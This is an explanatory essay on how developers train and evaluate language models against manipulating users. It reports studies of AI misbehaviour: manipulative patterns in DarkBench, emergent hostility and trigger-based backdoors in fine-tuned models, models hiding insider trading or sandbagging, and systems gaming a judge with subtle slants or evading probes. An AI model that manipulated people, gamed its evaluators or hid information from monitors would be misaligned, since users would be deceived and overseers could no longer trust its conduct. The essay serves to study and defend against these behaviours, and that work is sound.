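Developers already train language models against manipulation without a precise definition of it. They describe the conduct they want in ordinary language, have people or other models judge replies against the description, and train the model towards replies that score well. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes treats relying on learned human judgement as giving up on a True Name. Learned judgement could still be good enough if models learn what their developers had in mind and keep applying it when a manipulative reply would score higher.

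### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude, defines manipulation as trying to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition doesn't help much by itself, because a reader has to know already which means are illegitimate, but the document also gives examples. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not bribe people into believing things or exploit their psychological weaknesses.

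A separate rule against deception covers true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. Under another rule, Claude should protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks with so many people that a slight push towards its own views could affect a whole society.

These rules settle some of the cases that divide philosophers. A frightening road-safety film is acceptable if crashes are that frightening. The booking chatbot that asked about the weather in New York said nothing false, but it had a hidden aim, and Anthropic tells Claude not to pursue hidden agendas. Guilt trips are harder, because Claude has to judge how much guilt the person's act deserves. The rule therefore depends on value judgments, which Anthropic accepts because it cares more about how well Claude handles particular situations than about Claude's ethical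 theories.

The honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a persuasive essay for a user doesn't break them. If someone wants help manipulating a third person, Claude has to use its rules about harm to decide whether to help.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes a commitment not to let people use the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The edition of 29 October 2026 leaves this commitment unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The commitment restricts what people do with the models, while other passages cover how a model treats its user. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, said models should help users make their own best decisions, partly by "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

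OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 edition, which the company reorganised around five values, including human agency. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, a model could use a guess about the user's considered view as a reason to raise a question, but not as a reason to steer them.

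Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault if the examples are meant to teach a concept, because easy cases don't distinguish the intended concept from similar ones.

### Turning a document into a training signal

A model doesn't obey a document just because its developer has published it. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to train on written principles, which they called Constitutional AI. It has two stages:

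1. The model writes a reply, criticises it in the light of a principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten replies.
2. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a model acting as judge picks the one that fits a principle better. Many such choices train a preference model, whose scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a customer asks whether to buy a more expensive phone tariff. One reply falsely claims that the offer ends tonight, the other compares the costs, and the judge prefers the comparison. The model can't learn from that choice alone whether the problem was the falsehood, the time pressure or the lack of prices. Developers need many varied pairs to separate these explanations, and the model's inductive bias determines which of the remaining ones it learns.

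Teaching a model the reason for a rule may help it avoid manipulation that the rule doesn't mention. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes Anthropic's current approach as teaching the model why certain behaviours matter. A model that has learned only "don't invent deadlines" might still exaggerate how few tariffs are left, whereas one that has learned that the customer should be able to weigh the choice calmly has a reason to avoid both. Researchers have to test whether models extend reasons in this way.

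Models still don't fully follow their developers' published rules. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect its new Model Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, also describes significant gaps. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

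### Recognising manipulation

A model that judges other models' replies for manipulation must first be able to recognise it. In 2024, Yuxin Wang and colleagues published MentalManip, a set of 4,000 dialogues from fiction that people had labelled for manipulation and its techniques. The language models they tested had trouble detecting manipulation and identifying the techniques. Newer models would probably do better, but the study is a useful warning that recognising a blatant lie is a different skill from recognising pressure between two characters.

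Agreement with human labels can also look better than it is. Suppose that people mark 10 of 100 replies as manipulative. A judge that never flags anything agrees with them 90 per cent of the time. A second judge flags 10 replies, five of which the people had marked, and it also agrees 90 per cent of the time. Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

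For the judge that never flags anything, κ is zero. For the second judge, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, but this judge still misses half of the manipulative replies.

A high score would show only that the judge matches the people who labelled the data. Users in the study by Sharma and colleagues often gave good ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, and a judge that predicted those ratings perfectly would rate the conversations highly too. Expert labels may be better, but experts disagree about default options and guilt trips, and no judge can match conflicting labels for the same case.

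### How models behave in tests

A model that can recognise manipulation in someone else's message can still use it. *DarkBench* (Esben Kran and colleagues, 2025) tests models' conduct directly, using 660 prompts designed to bring out six undesirable patterns. These include flattery, attempts to keep the user talking, favouritism towards the developer's products, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it. The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models and used other language models to judge the replies.

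The patterns appeared in 48 per cent of conversations on average, ranging from 30 to 61 per cent across models. The prompts invited bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often the patterns occur in ordinary use. The differences between patterns are more informative. Sneaking appeared in 79 per cent of the relevant conversations and flattery in only 13 per cent. Training had evidently suppressed some patterns much better than others, which we wouldn't expect if "don't manipulate" were a single lesson. But not all six patterns count as manipulation under every definition, and some prompts may have been harder than others.

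In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold measures what people could do with a model if they misused it, so a model well below it might still flatter its users every day, and one above it might behave impeccably unless someone instructs it otherwise.

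*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people. More than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India took part in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The number of manipulative tactics the model used didn't reliably predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a developer can't use one measurement as a substitute for the other. If training halves the number of recognisable tactics, users may be no harder to sway, because the model may have become more persuasive in other ways, possibly including good arguments.

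### Training a model to persuade

Researchers have also done the opposite and trained models to be persuasive, which shows the effect of rewarding a model for changing minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They compared people's opinions before and after the conversations, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

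Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made them up to 27 per cent more so. Adapting messages to the individual mattered less. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But where the training and prompting methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

This is strong evidence that a developer can't reward persuasion and assume the model will stay honest. It doesn't prove that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of true ones, and people may be responding to the amount of evidence rather than the errors. If so, a developer could penalise false claims without making the model much less persuasive. That would remove the lies, but the model would still be very good at selecting true facts for their effect,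 as the prosecutor selected his investigation.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Winning an argument isn't manipulation, and a charity may deserve the donation, but these results weaken the hope that people will resist a model that pushes them in a bad direction.

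Byrnes considers making a system bad at manipulation even if it is motivated to manipulate, just as a person can be an excellent engineer but socially clueless. He thinks this would be very hard to sustain because a competent enough system would eventually figure people out. It already seems too late to do this with language models, since the systems people use for advice are also skilled at persuasion.

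### Does one lesson spread to others?

Developers can't write an example of every manipulative act, so the model has to learn from some cases to avoid the rest. It is more likely to do so if it treats manipulation as one category.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users computer code with security flaws and didn't warn them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

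The researchers then trained another copy on the same kind of flawed code, but this time the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That model didn't become broadly hostile. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the exchange implied about the assistant. A helpful assistant might provide insecure code on request, but giving it to someone secretly suggests malice. A learner sensitive to this difference may have something like the concept Shah wanted, in which an adviser's purpose matters more than the words.

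If bad conduct spreads like this, good conduct might too. A model trained not to lie to customers might also stop frightening them. But the trait that spread in the experiment seems to have been much broader than manipulation. Insecure code, contempt for humans and bad advice have little in common except that a malicious character might produce all of them. So the result supports the idea that models group behaviour by character, but gives little evidence about whether they treat manipulation as a distinct group.

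The spread also has limits. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it then gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained kept giving sound advice to most clients while encouraging harmful habits in the gullible ones. A model can learn a rule and an exception to it. If training rewards manipulation only with certain users, the model's good conduct with everyone else may be a poor guide to how it treats them.

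A more direct test would train one group of models to avoid lies and another to avoid emotional pressure, then measure both behaviours in both groups. It would also have to measure unrelated misconduct, such as writing insecure code. If training against lies also reduced emotional pressure but not insecure code, that would suggest the models had learned a category about as broad as manipulation. If all three improved, the models would probably have learned to behave better in general. Developers might be happy with that, but it wouldn't show that manipulation is a natural category.

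### Looking for the distinction inside a model

Researchers can also look for the distinction in a model's internal activity. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and some directions in the space of such lists correspond to recognisable features. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found directions for character traits. They instructed a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and subtracted the average internal activity in the second case from the average in the first. The resulting vector is a direction along which the model's activity shifts as the trait gets stronger.

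The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a trait's vector while the model was writing strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. The model's shift along the vector during training also tracked how much the trait changed, so developers could use that shift to spot training data likely to cause trouble. In one technique, the researchers added the unwanted vector during training and removed it afterwards. This reduced the pressure on the model to develop the trait itself, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a harmless dose.

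This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because changing the vector changed what the model did. But none of the three main traits is manipulation. Sycophancy covers flattery, while evil includes an intention to manipulate along with much else. Having a vector for each also doesn't show that flattery and malice are separate in the model, because the researchers described the traits separately and their method finds a direction for whatever they describe.

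Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) came closer by training a probe to detect deception. They trained it on simple examples of honest and dishonest replies, then tried it on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. When they set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, it caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive replies. The researchers still didn't consider it a robust defence.

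The probe worked on kinds of deception that were not in its training examples, which suggests that the model represents many kinds of deception in a similar way. This fits the view that deception is the part of manipulation that comes closest to being a natural category. The result may not extend to guilt trips or selective truth, which need their own tests because a model can use either without saying anything it believes to be false.

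Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model. The model might use it to avoid manipulating people, use it to predict which messages will work on them, or not use it at all. To find out, researchers would have to alter the feature and see whether the model's choices changed, particularly when manipulation would help the model achieve its goal. A model trained against a probe can lower the probe's reading by encoding the information elsewhere, so developers who want the probe to remain a reliable check should be careful about using it as a reward.

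### What the judge misses

Training against a judge rewards whatever the judge fails to notice. Suppose the audit system can give the manager a neutral answer, a crudely slanted one or a subtly slanted one. The judge imposes a penalty of 0.3 whenever it flags an answer as manipulative:

| Answer | Score on the task | Chance of a flag | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.66 | 5% | 0.645 |
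| Crude slant | 0.82 | 90% | 0.55 |
| Subtle slant | 0.78 | 10% | 0.75 |

Adding the judge makes training favour the subtle slant instead of the crude one. The rate of flagged answers falls from 90 to 10 per cent, even though the system still slants every answer.

Raising the penalty helps less than one might expect because the judge also flags some neutral answers. The neutral answer scores higher than the slanted one only if the penalty is above 2.4, eight times the original. At that penalty, the neutral answer scores 0.54, and an evasive reply that tells the manager nothing could easily score more. Improving the judge would work better. If it caught the subtle slant half the time, the original penalty of 0.3 would be enough.

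Developers can improve a judge by finding manipulative replies it misses and training it on them. This works as long as people can recognise those replies when they see them. Williams and colleagues showed how it can fail. Their filter removed the replies it detected, but the chatbot still became harmful.

One advantage of constitutional training over a filter is that it doesn't have to reward manipulation heavily and then try to catch it. If developers mostly reward honest and useful replies, the penalty for manipulation has less reward to offset. This may be why the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't make disempowering replies much more common. The objection is strongest when a company also rewards something else, such as users' ratings, time spent in the app or completed sales.

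### When the standard moves

A judge's standards can also change over time, and the system may be one of the causes. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants a certain outcome in the world and also wants to respect people's preferences and follow social norms. He worries that the first desire will eventually prevail. The AI wouldn't have to break any norm, because it could gradually shift the norms towards its preferred outcome, perhaps without intending to.

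Suppose people rate the pressure in a message from 0 to 100 and object to anything more than 2 points above what they are used to. If each message is 2 points stronger than the last and people get used to each one, the pressure rises by 40 points after 20 messages without anyone objecting. A judge trained on fresh labels each year would learn the new standard and would not flag the messages.

One remedy is to keep old labelled cases and check new systems against them. The people who labelled the old cases can't have been influenced by a system that didn't exist yet. But the old labels also don't reflect later changes in what people accept, some of which are for the better. Developers could compare the old and new labels and investigate the cases where they differ, without assuming that either set is right.

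A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests having the AI evaluate the whole course of events, not only whether people at the end would approve. The part of the AI that cares about norms might then notice a pattern of small pushes and object to it. Byrnes finds this plausible but isn't confident it would happen. His worry is about brain-like AI. It applies to language models only to the extent that they pursue their own outcomes over many conversations, or that training on yearly feedback produces the same drift without that aim.

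The problem is more direct when an AI helps write the rules it will be trained on. Another commenter would let AI systems help people understand the considerations relevant to a model spec, but wouldn't let the systems take into account how people's resulting beliefs will affect the document. If a system thinks the usual interpretation of a rule is a mistake, it should leave a note explaining why, instead of quietly framing the discussion to get a different rule. People could then inspect the system's influence, although someone would still have to notice when the framing is slanted.

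Developers can also ask the public how models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the views of over 1,000 people around the world. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. Asking the public guards against a standard that reflects only the views of the company's employees. It protects less against a slow change in what the public accepts, because a survey records what people think at the time.

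### Telling the system not to manipulate you

One way to give users a veto, as in the example of the AI that likes pink ponies, is to instruct the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative and to report any doubtful case. The alignment researcher Seth Herd, who proposed this, thinks it may be adequate, though not perfect.

Herd's main argument is that an AI whose main desire is to follow instructions needs only an instruction not to manipulate people. Developers who instead give an AI human values have to make its dislike of manipulation stronger than its other desires, perhaps stronger than all of them together. The instruction-following AI would use its full intelligence to work out what the user would count as manipulation, so it would have to fool itself, rather than a crude detector, to get round the ban.

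His opponent replies that the AI doesn't need to deceive itself. It only has to look for plans that produce ponies and that the user, when asked, wouldn't call manipulative. Suppose there are 100 manipulative messages that all work better than the best honest one, and the user would object to 95 of them if the AI described them. If the AI chose among them at random, the user's standard would stop 95 per cent of the manipulation. But an AI that picks the most effective message that passes will choose one of the remaining five every time.

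The opponent adds that the AI might change the facts it has to report, by committing in advance to a plan that sounds less worrying so that an honest answer wouldn't alarm anyone. He also thinks the ponies stand for something real, since current training methods probably leave a system with some desire for positive feedback. Such a system would look for acceptable-sounding ways to get approval.

Herd answers that the AI will follow the instruction if it wants to do so more than it wants ponies. If he is right about the AI's motives, the 95 objections are enough, because the AI will recognise that the other five are against the spirit of the request and avoid them, but they aren't enough if it follows only the letter. The dispute is therefore mostly about what training produces, not whether the user can define manipulation. OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well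 as the letter, but a written request doesn't establish which of the two a model has learned to follow.

With present systems, a manager could, with almost no effort, instruct the audit system to identify which option would be easier for the system and to give the best case for the other. This would expose the most obvious slant, provided the system can report its own incentives accurately.

### Asking both sides

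Political answers are hard to judge because people who disagree about an issue also disagree about what counts as a fair account of it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". When someone asks about a controversial subject, the system should give an answer that the same share of people on each side would accept as fairly including their view, and that share should be as large as possible.

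Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but people of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by as much as two percentage points.

A developer could train away such an effect by penalising any change in how people intend to vote. Stray argues that this would train the system to keep people from changing their minds, for example by hiding good arguments or even lying. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, because a slanted answer can contain only true statements.

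Suppose that a city is considering a ban on cars in its centre, and that researchers show four possible answers to supporters and opponents of the ban:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly arguments for the ban | 95% | 40% |
| Mostly arguments against it | 30% | 85% |
| The best arguments on both sides | 60% | 60% |
| A vague refusal to discuss it | 35% | 35% |

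The third answer wins. Choosing by average approval would favour the first, at 67.5 per cent, and requiring only equal approval would allow the refusal. Survey respondents judge whether the answer represents their view fairly among others, so they can approve of it even if they would have preferred a one-sided answer. With enough of these surveys, developers could train a model to predict each side's approval and use its predictions as a reward, much as they now use a preference model.

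This is a good way to catch what a judge misses, because opponents have a strong reason to point out an omission that supporters wouldn't notice. A system would have to find a slant that neither side recognises, which is harder than getting one past a single judge. The method also allows people to change their minds, as long as both sides accept that they heard a fair account first.

Stray's proposal depends heavily on who counts as a side. He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, but he admits that choosing the sides is probably the hardest part. He would normally leave out the case for a flat Earth, but include it if the user believes the Earth is flat. Someone could also corrupt the training data to make a fringe position look popular. On the most bitterly disputed subjects, approval may be low whatever the answer, because partisans tend to see even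 careful reporting as hostile. Stray suggests that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 per cent approval from each side.

The October 2026 Model Spec has a simpler rule for political slant. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In one example Mowshowitz quotes, a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics think of the decision instead of silently giving the Democratic view. This rule prevents flattery, but Stray's test would also catch a slant that the user never asked for and doesn't share.

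Neither approach extends easily to private advice. On political questions, organised groups know the arguments and will complain about a bad summary. There is no such group to consult when a manager is deciding how many invoices to check, or when a lonely person asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner. A developer could use a second model to argue the other side, but would also have to train that model not to manipulate people.
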